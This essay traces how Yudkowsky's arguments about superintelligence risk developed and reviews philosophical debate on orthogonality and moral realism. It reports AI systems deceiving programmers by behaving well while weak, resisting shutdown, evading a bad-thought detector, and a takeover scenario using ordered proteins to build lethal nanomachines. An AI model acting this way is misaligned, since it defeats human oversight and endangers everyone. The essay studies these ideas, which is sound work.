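| The first attempt must succeed | June 2001 | Wiener, 1960, in part |
| Good intentions earn no allowance | May 2004 | Wiener, 1960, by implication |

These dates show when Yudkowsky wrote each idea down, which isn't always when he began to worry about it. On his website, he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

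### Past human level

Max More doubted the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and he noted that this was unusual. Most people who heard Vinge's ideas accepted that step but doubted that anyone would build human-level AI.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky answered More with a model of three quantities. Power is the computing hardware an AI has. Efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of that hardware. Intelligence is the result, and it includes skill at programming. Power is fixed in the short run, or at least capped, even if the cap is the entire Internet. But a smarter AI can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore smarter again.

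Whether this loop gets anywhere depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers raise an AI's intelligence by 10 points, and that every gain lets the AI rewrite its code for a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain is

10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … = 10 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, the AI gains 20 points in all and stops, and with *r* at 0.9 it gains 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains never die out. Yudkowsky called a point where the gains die out a bottleneck, and the point where they become self-sustaining the Transcend Point. Later, the AI would also be smart enough to design better hardware, so its power would grow along with its efficiency.

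Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to hit its worst bottleneck before an AI understood its own architecture, when it could speed up its existing parts but couldn't design new ones. He cited as a precedent Lenat's program Eurisko, which could not write itself abilities for new subjects. Once an AI got past this bottleneck, he expected it to pass human level without stopping again.

His reason was that a program with human understanding would still have a computer's speed. He imagined Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, a player who could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second. He also imagined a programmer who perceives code as directly as people perceive shapes. Such an AI would program better than the people who wrote it, and the loop depends on programming skill.

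More's best evidence was that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that *r* drops at our level for any mind. Yudkowsky took this seriously and said that, put this way, the drop began to sound almost inevitable. But he pointed out that human brains don't rewrite themselves. Genes direct the process that wires a brain, and greater intelligence doesn't improve that process. He also noted that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so its energy use, rather than a limit on intelligence, could explain why evolution stopped enlarging it.

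This is a good reply to More. If humans never had the loop, the fact that we are all stuck at one level is little evidence of where a loop would stall. But the reply doesn't show that *r* is high anywhere else, and Yudkowsky admitted that his claim about the last bottleneck was "just a guess".

Yudkowsky thought the amount of hardware might matter as much as the design. Suppose people program so clumsily that their first AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then learns to run as efficiently as a brain, it needs only 1% of its hardware to maintain its old level of intelligence and can use the other 99% to become smarter. If people instead program so well that an AI reaches human level on a tenth of a brain's computing power, it may find little left to improve and have no spare hardware, so it could stay at human level through two or three doublings of computer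 power. This is the case in which More would be right, and Yudkowsky expected it to last ten years at most.

The later versions of these arguments are shorter. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues still weighed the tendency of some improvements to make further ones easier against the tendency to find the easiest improvements first. They expected there to be more than enough hardware by the time anyone had the right software. They also suggested that humans may be the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilization, since they were the first able to do so.

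In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky relied mainly on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero is strong evidence that human level is not a natural stopping point, but weaker evidence for the 1998 loop of self-redesign, because it improved through practice and did not redesign itself. Good had already described the loop in 1965, so Yudkowsky mostly added an account of where it might stall.

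Yudkowsky also kept his view that an AI would next turn to nanotechnology. In his 1999 plan, it used a small laboratory in the Institute's basement to build nanomachines that would protect everyone. In his 2022 scenario, it emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, gets somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, and so obtains a tiny factory. Machines from this factory enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. He kept a version of the guardian idea too, writing that whoever first builds a safe AI must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building a deadly one. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he said he didn't advocate this.

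### Why almost any goal calls for atoms

Yudkowsky had written in 1996 and 1998 that superintelligences might use people for spare atoms. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They argue that people need scarce resources to live, and an AI may have other uses for those resources. It might, for example, take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

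That still leaves open whether an AI would want so much. An AI that calculates pi doesn't obviously need the whole planet. The claim that it would want the planet anyway depends on what is now called instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate aims are useful for most final goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that advanced AIs of almost any kind will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted.

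Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agreed with the idea but disliked the word. A drive sounds like an urge, he wrote, and nobody has an urge to fill out a tax return, though most people have good reason to do it. He listed five aims that would help an agent with a wide range of goals. For the AI that calculates pi, they work like this:

- **Survival.** If someone switches the AI off, it calculates no more digits. It needn't value its life for its own sake.
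- **Keeping its goal.** A later version that wanted something else would stop calculating.
- **Greater intelligence**, which might reveal a faster method.
- **Better technology**, which yields faster computers from the same materials.
- **More resources**, which yield more computers.

*Creating Friendly AI* contains most of this list seven years before Omohundro's paper. In it, Yudkowsky described "convergent subgoals", which appear under many different final goals without anyone designing them. An AI with a typical goal system would favor a future that contains a capable agent with the same goals. The AI's own survival is the easiest way to arrange that, but an agent with identical goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do as well. Yudkowsky welcomed some convergent subgoals, such as self-improvement and curiosity, but wanted to avoid others, such as preserving the existing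 goals and turning human bodies into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

He explained that if nothing in the AI's goals favors leaving things as they are, even a tiny gain is enough reason for it to convert the whole solar system. He had this premise in June 2001 but, by his own account, didn't apply it to his old design until 2002.

Part of the idea was already present in 1999. Yudkowsky's interim goal system worked only because becoming smarter helps with almost any goal, including an unknown one. He used this instrumental convergence to give an AI something to do, but he didn't extend the reasoning to the atoms an AI would need to become smarter.

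Yudkowsky and Bostrom both allowed that some AIs wouldn't try to survive, such as one that wants to end its own existence. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI with a one-time goal, which nothing could later undo, would have no use for itself afterward. It might become inactive, keep pursuing some leftover subgoal, or act at random. Bostrom partly answered this second case with the example of an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips, which can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. If it is 99.9% sure, a check that removes half the remaining doubt raises its chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, the next check by 0.025, and so on. Each check is worth some resources to an AI that has no better use for them.

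Bostrom still concluded only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these aims. An agent that could not easily collect resources might not find expansion worthwhile, and he thought powerful rivals complicated the argument in ways that nobody fully understood.

In 2001 Yudkowsky said that convergent subgoals were not "a killer problem for Friendly AI", since an AI that wants resources in order to be Friendly has no reason to kill people for them. This is correct, but it means the danger depends on the AI's goals, and an AI whose goals leave people out will take them apart for resources. Yudkowsky already accepted this in 2001, and he later revised his view of how likely such goals were.

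Yudkowsky also became less confident that an AI would let people correct it. His 2001 design was supposed to make the AI want correction. By 2022 he thought willingness to be shut down goes against the way goal-directed systems reason, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The Institute had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it. That failure is better evidence than anything he had in 2001, though it doesn't prove that no such formula exists.

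### Mistakes that nothing corrects

By December 1998 Yudkowsky had described an AI that keeps people alive and screaming because someone misdefined "human". *Creating Friendly AI* has a simpler case, the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which someone asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into computers to solve it. Yudkowsky introduced this as one of the failures people most often asked about, so he wasn't claiming to have invented it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard AI textbook, credit Minsky with a version in which the AI takes over the Earth's resources, but don't say when he thought of it.

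Yudkowsky's reply in 2001 was reassuring. He argued that if the AI wanted the proof only because a person had asked for it, an AI smart enough to convert the solar system would also be smart enough to realize that doing so would not serve that person. If AIs were prone to such mistakes, programmers would first see many harmless ones in the laboratory. Otherwise, the disaster could happen only if solving the problem were made the AI's ultimate goal, which he said would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

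In 2003 Yudkowsky told Bill Hibbard that a well-meant plan could end just as badly, and that it would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to win. By 2022 he had dropped his reassurance about laboratories altogether. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that many problems won't appear while an AI is weak enough to be safe. One is that the AI may behave well to deceive its programmers. Suppose this is one of twenty-one problems that appear one after another as AIs become more capable. If you don't know where deception comes in the order, the middle is a fair guess, and then ten of the other problems appear only after the AI may have begun to pretend. The middle position is an assumption, as he said, but even if deception came much later, laboratory tests would be less reassuring than he had thought in 2001.

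He had once also taken comfort in the idea that a Friendly AI would fix its makers' errors, even an unconscious prejudice that had got into its source code. But an AI would fix the prejudice only if it already regarded the prejudice as a mistake.

Yudkowsky later illustrated the point on his website with a thought experiment. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed and knows that he would kill them after taking it. A mind that can edit itself will likewise tend to keep the goals it started with. This is good if the goals are right, but it also means that a mind that starts with the wrong goals will tend to keep them.

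In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky also argued that learning doesn't correct an AI's goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, but when an AI has a bad goal, "reality doesn't 'hit back'". In 1998 he had expected the facts to support correct goals as they support correct astronomy.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had figured all this out "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to prompt him. The list archive shows that this is wrong for at least this premise, which Bostrom had argued for in February 1999. Yudkowsky eventually reached the conclusion by his own route, but Bostrom had presented it to him three years earlier.

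### A small target and a single attempt

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wasn't much troubled by the difficulty of saying what people want. He wrote that if 95% of the world's population thinks it would be bad for an AI to wipe out the human species, programmers have at least one definite target. He knew that hitting it was a separate question, but he expected even a reckless project to need less than a tenth as much programming for Friendliness as for the rest of the AI.

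By May 2004 he thought that people have hundreds of separate drives, and that the hardest problem was to specify any goal that didn't automatically kill everyone. The 2010 paper adds that we can't see the complexity of human values through introspection, and that copying our present values exactly would also be a mistake. For example, an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

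*AGI Ruin* set a standard for success far below a perfect match with human values. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thought the target was small even when it included every outcome in which somebody lives. By then he considered coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 proposal, far out of reach for a first try.

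Yudkowsky was already stressing the importance of the first try in 2001. A table in *Creating Friendly AI* contrasts the common assumption that someone can always pull the plug on the first version with the assumption he recommended to designers, "Get it right the first time". Another entry says that even among millions of AIs, a single unFriendly one can severely damage humanity. At that stage he was recommending a safety margin, like building a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. He thought it might take little effort, and hoped the designers would look back and see that they had succeeded easily.

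In 2022 he said that most of the danger comes from having only one attempt. He thought that if people could go back and try again whenever an AI destroyed everything, they would learn within a hundred years which ideas work. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thought, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Herated the problem as solvable, but thought people were not on course to solve it in time.

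He also described how difficult fields normally mature. Bright young people start out sure of themselves, fail, and become cynical veterans who warn the next generation. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, for instance, expected significant progress toward machine intelligence in one summer. If the first serious failure kills everyone, no veterans are left to warn the next generation. Yudkowsky's own plan to start a seed AI in a basement fits this pattern well, though he didn't mention it.

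In 1960 Wiener was already worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene, which is part of this premise. He also implied that meaning well is no protection. Yudkowsky said in 1998 that Michael Lorrey's good intentions frightened him, but he didn't yet see that his own might be just as dangerous. He dated the thought that nobody grades on a curve to late 2002, but the earliest text with a similar claim is from May 2004, when he wrote that what programmers want makes no difference unless they solve the technical problems. The 2025 book applies this standard to the AI companies. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 11* accompanies the chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

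### Two reversals

Yudkowsky held some of these premises the whole time, above all that an AI would improve itself quickly and then have enormous power. He changed his mind about whether it would find good goals unaided. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* lists questions the 2025 book answers, including whether sufficiently intelligent AIs would discover that the right thing to do is help everyone flourish, and whether being replaced by something smarter would be a meaningful end for humanity. In 1996 Yudkowsky would have said yes to the first, and in 1998 he leaned toward yes on the second, so the book is partly a reply to his own earlier views.

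He also reversed his view of governments, though that took much longer. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky rejected both regulation and Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. He expected Congress to choose strict-sounding but unworkable rules, such as Asimov laws that nobody could override. He also doubted that any law could require Friendliness. He argued that a law can force programmers to write code that looks well organized, but can't make them understand what good organization is.

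Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. If someone thought the whole planet could give up computing, he wanted to see it give up nuclear weapons first, as a test. He suspected that people would favor a ban because it seemed to offer complete safety. In his example, one policy has a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of extinction and a 5% chance of avoiding the risk entirely, while another carries a 20% risk. The first policy's overall risk of extinction is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, but it can feel better because it includes some hope of no risk.

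His best argument was that as computers improve, building an AI takes less skill, but making it Friendly takes as much as ever. Under a ban that didn't stop computers from improving, AI would therefore come within reach of hostile governments, then small groups, and finally a lone hacker. He mentioned stopping that improvement as well, but dismissed the idea.

Most of this argument is still in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky wrote there that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argued that restraint by all the powerful actors only delays the end unless hardware and software progress both stop completely around the world. So as late as 2022, he wrote that people can't just "decide not to build AGI." In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for this kind of worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI staff included a draft treaty in the online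 resources they assembled for the 2025 book.

Yudkowsky could change his mind about a ban without abandoning the argument about computing power. Suppose a careful team has a 50% chance of building a safe AI and a careless one has a 5% chance. A ban that stops only the careful team is a disaster. But if the careful team's chance is also 5%, stopping it loses nothing, and any delay to the careless team is a gain. Yudkowsky's opposition to a ban made sense while he thought the Institute could succeed. Supporters of a treaty still have to address his doubts about enforcement, whether or not anyone can build a safe AI.

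*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes a 2004 message in which someone urged the Institute to put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other approaches, such as the study of human cognition. Although this suggestion was much milder than a call to halt, the Institute still kept planning to build the AI itself.

### What nobody had written yet

In the early texts, an AI is a program that people write. Its goals are in its code or in lessons its programmers deliberately taught it, and if they can't see what it is thinking, it is because the AI is hiding its thoughts. *Creating Friendly AI* warned that an AI would probably succeed in hiding its thoughts if it tried. It also recommended keeping readable logs, which is possible only if the AI's thinking can be recorded in a form people can understand.

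*AGI Ruin* describes AI systems as "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers produced by training, which nobody can read even when the AI isn't hiding anything. Yudkowsky added that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts the detector misses. In 2001 he had included "self-opaque neural nets" in a list of assumptions that make a designer's job easier. He reasoned that an AI unable to read its own workings couldn't rewrite its goals or resist when programmers changed them. He didn't consider in that passage that the programmers might also be unable to read the AI's workings.

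Training also creates a problem that has no real counterpart in the early texts. In the stories of 1998 to 2004, the AI does what its goal requires and the goal turns out to be wrong. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that even a perfectly chosen training signal wouldn't give the AI the matching goal. Training rewards behavior, and many goals produce the same behavior during training. Those goals may lead to different behavior once the AI is more powerful and has new options.

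His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only on how many descendants they left, yet it produced people who use contraception. In a thought experiment in the 2025 book, aliens who know what our ancestors needed to eat try to guess what we will like, and they don't think of ice cream.

In 1998 Yudkowsky had used the same fact, that people replaced the goals evolution gave them with their own, to argue the opposite. He thought it showed that intelligent minds drop arbitrary goals in favor of better ones. By 2022 he took it as a sign that minds don't end up with the goals their training selects for. The later reading needs fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require our goals to be better than evolution's. But it rests on one case, as he admitted, and AI developers can choose their training examples and inspect the results as they go, which evolution could not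 do. He was impatient with such objections and answered that people should take seriously the one warning they have.

The closest thing to this worry in 2001 was a remark that Friendliness would be harder to achieve if programmers evolved an AI instead of designing it. Those programmers would still have known they were giving up control over its design. Yudkowsky didn't expect to use evolution himself, and he saw it mainly as a future danger, once computers were powerful enough to make it practical.

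Even taken together, the premises in the table don't make doom nearly certain. According to a Lawfare article, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. By 2004 Yudkowsky had a firm answer to the second question, and on the first he had concluded that a careless project would kill everyone. But he and the Institute still hoped that a careful project would not, and they were recruiting people for one. To become nearly certain of doom, he also had to believe that nobody would be careful enough in time. In 2022 he wrote that AI safety researchers were making no real progress, that there was no plan, and that after more than twenty years he was still the one writing the list.

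## Since 2004: Does greater intelligence bring better morality?

Yudkowsky came to fear superintelligence when he gave up the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and do it. Philosophers still disagree about that belief, and people were publishing new defenses of versions of it in 2026. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
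2. A superintelligence would know which ones are true.
3. Anyone who knows what is right is moved to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would do what is right.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He grants that if they are all true, even a superintelligence built to make paperclips would probably abandon paperclips for something better, but he doubts that they are all true.

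Even if the conclusion is true, people might not survive. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If pleasure is the only thing of value, a superintelligence that did what is right would turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best material for that. Bostrom suggested that people might keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion galaxies. He had offered Yudkowsky a smaller version of this bargain in 1998. But people could make such a bargain only if they could choose the AI's values, and they couldn't if the three premises were true.

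### Knowing and caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics. About 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the first premise, and 26% leaned the other way. On moral internalism, the third premise, 41% were for and 45% against. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would accept both premises. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

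Few philosophers today are outright moral skeptics, so the second premise has few declared opponents. It is harder to defend than this suggests, as Joe Carlsmith explains in an essay on "deep atheism". Some realists think moral truths lie outside nature and never affect anything in it. If so, nothing has made our moral intuitions match those truths, and a superintelligence would have no better way to find them. Other realists think reason lets us discover moral truths, much as it lets us discover mathematical ones. They should predict that humans, aliens and AIs will all agree about morality once they are intelligent enough.

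Carlsmith finds that few realists want to rely on this prediction. They tend to say a superintelligence would know what is good but might not care, which means giving up the third premise. He thinks this leaves them close to Yudkowsky's later view, since everyone agrees that a superintelligence would know what people mean by "good".

The dispute over the third premise goes back at least to David Hume, who held that a belief can't move anyone to act without some desire, and Immanuel Kant, who thought reason could supply the motive. Philosophers disagree about how to describe, for example, a professor of ethics who can explain better than anyone why cruelty is wrong, and who is cruel whenever it suits her. Externalists say that she knows cruelty is wrong and doesn't care. Strong internalists say this is impossible, because judging something wrong partly consists in being moved to avoid it.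 In their view, she uses the word "wrong" correctly but doesn't sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgments move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but a superintelligence might be neither.

Dung argues that even strong internalism is no protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment and doesn't predict what any machine will do. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist could say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. But the strong internalist would still have to accept that this might happen, which Dung calls "not comforting."

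The argument therefore uses "know" in two ways. If knowing what is right includes being moved to do it, the third premise is true by definition, but intelligence no longer guarantees that the second is true. If knowing means only being able to give the right answers, a superintelligence might well know what is right, but it's doubtful that the knowledge would move it to act. For the argument to work, someone would have to show that the kind of intelligence that makes a machine powerful also motivates it to do what is right.

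### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The name refers to a graph with intelligence and goals on orthogonal (perpendicular) axes, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use this skill to plan for any goal. An AI's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thought such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values, because its goal is much simpler.

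Bostrom also warned against generalizing from the minds we know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman that any creature would respond to, but it depends on the observer's mind. In the 1990s Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake about rightness by assuming that it would compel any mind that saw it.

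The words "nearly" and "in principle" stand for several caveats. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. And the thesis is only that a combination of goal and intelligence is possible, not that it would be easy to build.

The thesis can be true even if moral realism is also true. Suppose that some beliefs about right and wrong motivate whoever holds them. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override that motive, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it has nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire.

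Bostrom also separated intelligence from rationality. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom argued that the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if any fully rational being would understand the moral facts and act on them, a machine could lack that part of rationality and still be better than us at achieving its goals.

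This defends the thesis by giving "intelligence" a narrow meaning, but the narrow meaning is the relevant one if you want to know how dangerous a machine is. The greater weakness is that the thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then reason as if they had shown that it is likely. The complaint is fair, because showing that a machine could be built doesn't tell you which machines people are likely to build.

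The bare possibility is still a problem for Yudkowsky's 1998 view that arbitrary goals would almost certainly lose out in any AI humans could design. Armstrong's aim in defending the thesis was modest. He was writing for philosophers who assumed that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality, and he wanted them to argue for that assumption.

### An AI that has to learn its goal

Steve Petersen gave one in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He starts from the difficulty of stating a goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves much open. Do staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a computer simulation? Is something still a paperclip if nobody has any paper left to clip? Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its goal is.

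But learning seems to require a standard of success, and whatever standard the AI uses to improve its final goal looks like its real final goal. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means fitting beliefs and aims together while leaving all of them open to revision. He thinks people do this when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge did when he came to value warmth over money. Petersen argues that coherence can guide the choice of a goal without being a goal itself.

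Then he argues that coherence leads to ethics. He borrows a character called Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books an operation for a Tuesday and saves money on the anesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her plans conflict with what her later self will want. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its later selves, and for software that can copy itself there is no sharp line between a later self, a copy and a descendant.

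Petersen thinks the same holds in the other direction. The AI is the latest stage of a project that its designers began, so what they wanted helps determine its goal. They wanted paperclips that people could use, which rules out killing everyone to make them. If a designer wanted something terrible, her aims are still connected with other people's. An AI that tries to reconcile all these aims is, in Petersen's view, reasoning about ethics. He compares the result to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

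The step from the AI to its designers is doubtful. People who use contraception can accept that natural selection explains their desires without treating that explanation as an instruction. An AI could likewise learn exactly why its designers wanted paperclips and regard that as merely a fact about its origins. Petersen could answer that designers, unlike natural selection, have intentions. But children often know what their parents hoped for and choose something else, without being incoherent.

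Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also admits that his argument fails for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing to learn and "we would still be in serious trouble".

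Petersen gave about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His argument has roughly six steps, and if they were independent, each would need to be about 82% likely for all six to hold with that probability, so an argument can be plausible at every step and still probably fail. He sensibly concluded that people should be very careful, though he thought even a 30% chance should affect how much money they spend on the problem.

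### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) attack the argument for doom instead. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence like ours, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal that someone else has set. People with general intelligence can also ask whether their goals are worth having.

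Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. In the usual story, it realizes that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never realizes that it shouldn't stab people because stabbing hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its insights should stop there, since a program that can reason about the world outside the game should also be able to question the goal of winning.

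Häggström replied that the AI can have all these thoughts, but what happens next depends on how it evaluates them. Like Bostrom in 1999, he thinks an AI judges any new goal by the goal it already has, so one that makes paperclips would nearly always keep making them. An exception would be if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changed its goal, and promised to preserve a mountain of them if it did. The first AI would then agree to change because that would save more paperclips.

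He treats the moral thoughts similarly, such as the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, so a more intelligent AI is less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "reduces the amount of happiness in the world", the AI can accept the claim and carry on, because it doesn't care about happiness.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to follow them. It could reconsider its goals but might have no motive to change them.

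Müller and Cannon had considered the possibility that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. They thought this possibility would need its own defense, and they asked whether an AI that lacked motivation would be dangerous at all. But the AI in the story is strongly motivated to win at Go.

Their best evidence is that people revise their goals and act on the revisions. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since some hunger strikers starve themselves to death for a cause. His other answer is better. He argues that humans and AIs are different, so a link between intelligence and goals in humans need not exist in AIs. People start with many conflicting desires, and moral reflection can draw on the ones that favor other people, whereas an AI with a single goal has no other desires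 to draw on.

Dung also discusses a version of the argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, which depends more on evidence. Psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits, and Railton suggests that the abilities to respond to facts and to moral considerations may develop together. If so, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. Dung again answers that one can understand moral considerations without being motivated by them. But if Railton is right about how minds develop, responding to moral considerations includes caring about them. Although understanding and caring are distinct concepts, only evidence about how minds learn could show whether they occur separately in practice.

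### Does a mind have to keep its goals?

Both replies to Müller and Cannon assume that an AI will normally protect its goals from change. Häggström admits that this makes his reasoning a little circular, because if all the premises of the Tall Order were true, no superintelligence could stably keep a goal like making paperclips.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Being rational about means requires you to take the steps that serve the goals you have at the time. If an AI pursues its goal of making paperclips until it drops that goal, it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

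A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, replied with a formula by which an AI might judge the whole future, adding up how good each later moment looks by its current values. An AI that now values paperclips would give a low score to a future in which it stopped caring about them, because that future would contain fewer paperclips. The commenter thought people are roughly like this, and that companies would probably build such AIs because nobody has a good plan for making very useful ones that aren't. Another reader thought the dispute was only about the word "goal", and that an AI that cared about something harmful the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder would be frightening whatever we call it.

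These answers imply that the paper is partly right. Whether an AI keeps its goals depends on what kind of goals it has, and rationality alone doesn't determine this. But this gives us little reason to hope that the AI will become good. An AI that can abandon the goal of making paperclips might adopt the goal of making staples instead. For the change to be an improvement, something has to draw the AI toward better goals.

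Häggström describes a range of possibilities, which he credits to Armstrong, for where an AI's goal could settle as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle on almost any goal. If the Tall Order is right, it would always settle on the one correct morality. A third possibility is that it could settle on only a limited number of goals, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have to give the AI a starting goal close enough to a good one. In this third case, the Yudkowsky of 1998 would have been right that reflection changes goals but wrong to let an AI start with just any goal.

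### The old belief in 2026

Some recent writers go further than Petersen. In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, a blog post of 22 February, Morari (2026) calls the paperclip maximizer "a logical contradiction" and argues that this holds for any intelligence operating in the physical world. One of his premises is Ashby's law of requisite variety, roughly that a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to deal with. A mind that has to deal with people must understand them in detail, including their ethics, but it can use that understanding without sharing their values.

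Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) makes a stronger argument. It starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. Even 100 yes-or-no facts have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, far too many to examine one by one. Heylighen concludes that no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function, and that intelligence needs values to direct its attention to what is relevant.

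This is a good objection to a machine that scores every possible outcome before it acts, but a weaker one to a machine that takes shortcuts. Deep Blue couldn't examine every possible chess game, and it still beat Kasparov. An intelligent machine may need some values to guide its search, but it doesn't follow that they have to be good ones. Heylighen himself explains that evolution gave animals values that serve survival and reproduction. Such values solve the frame problem well enough for a crocodile, even though they don't make it moral.

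*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to Yudkowsky's view in 1997. It argues that an AI able to discover mathematical truths would discover moral ones too, and puts the chance that moral realism is true at about 85%. It also makes an argument he would have recognized: if realism is false, nothing matters, so it isn't bad if everyone dies. The post gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being right, which leaves a 7.5% chance (0.15 × 0.5) that realism is false and death still matters.

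As Yudkowsky saw in 2000, some people would want to live either way. The remaining 92.5% isn't the chance that a superintelligence would be good, because even if realism is true, the AI still has to discover the moral truths and care about them.

Others welcome a future run by AIs without expecting intelligence alone to make it good. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (24 June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The essay describes today's AIs as "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". It proposes AIs that reason about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments, because people may be badly wrong about what matters and would probably ignore the right answer if they heard it.

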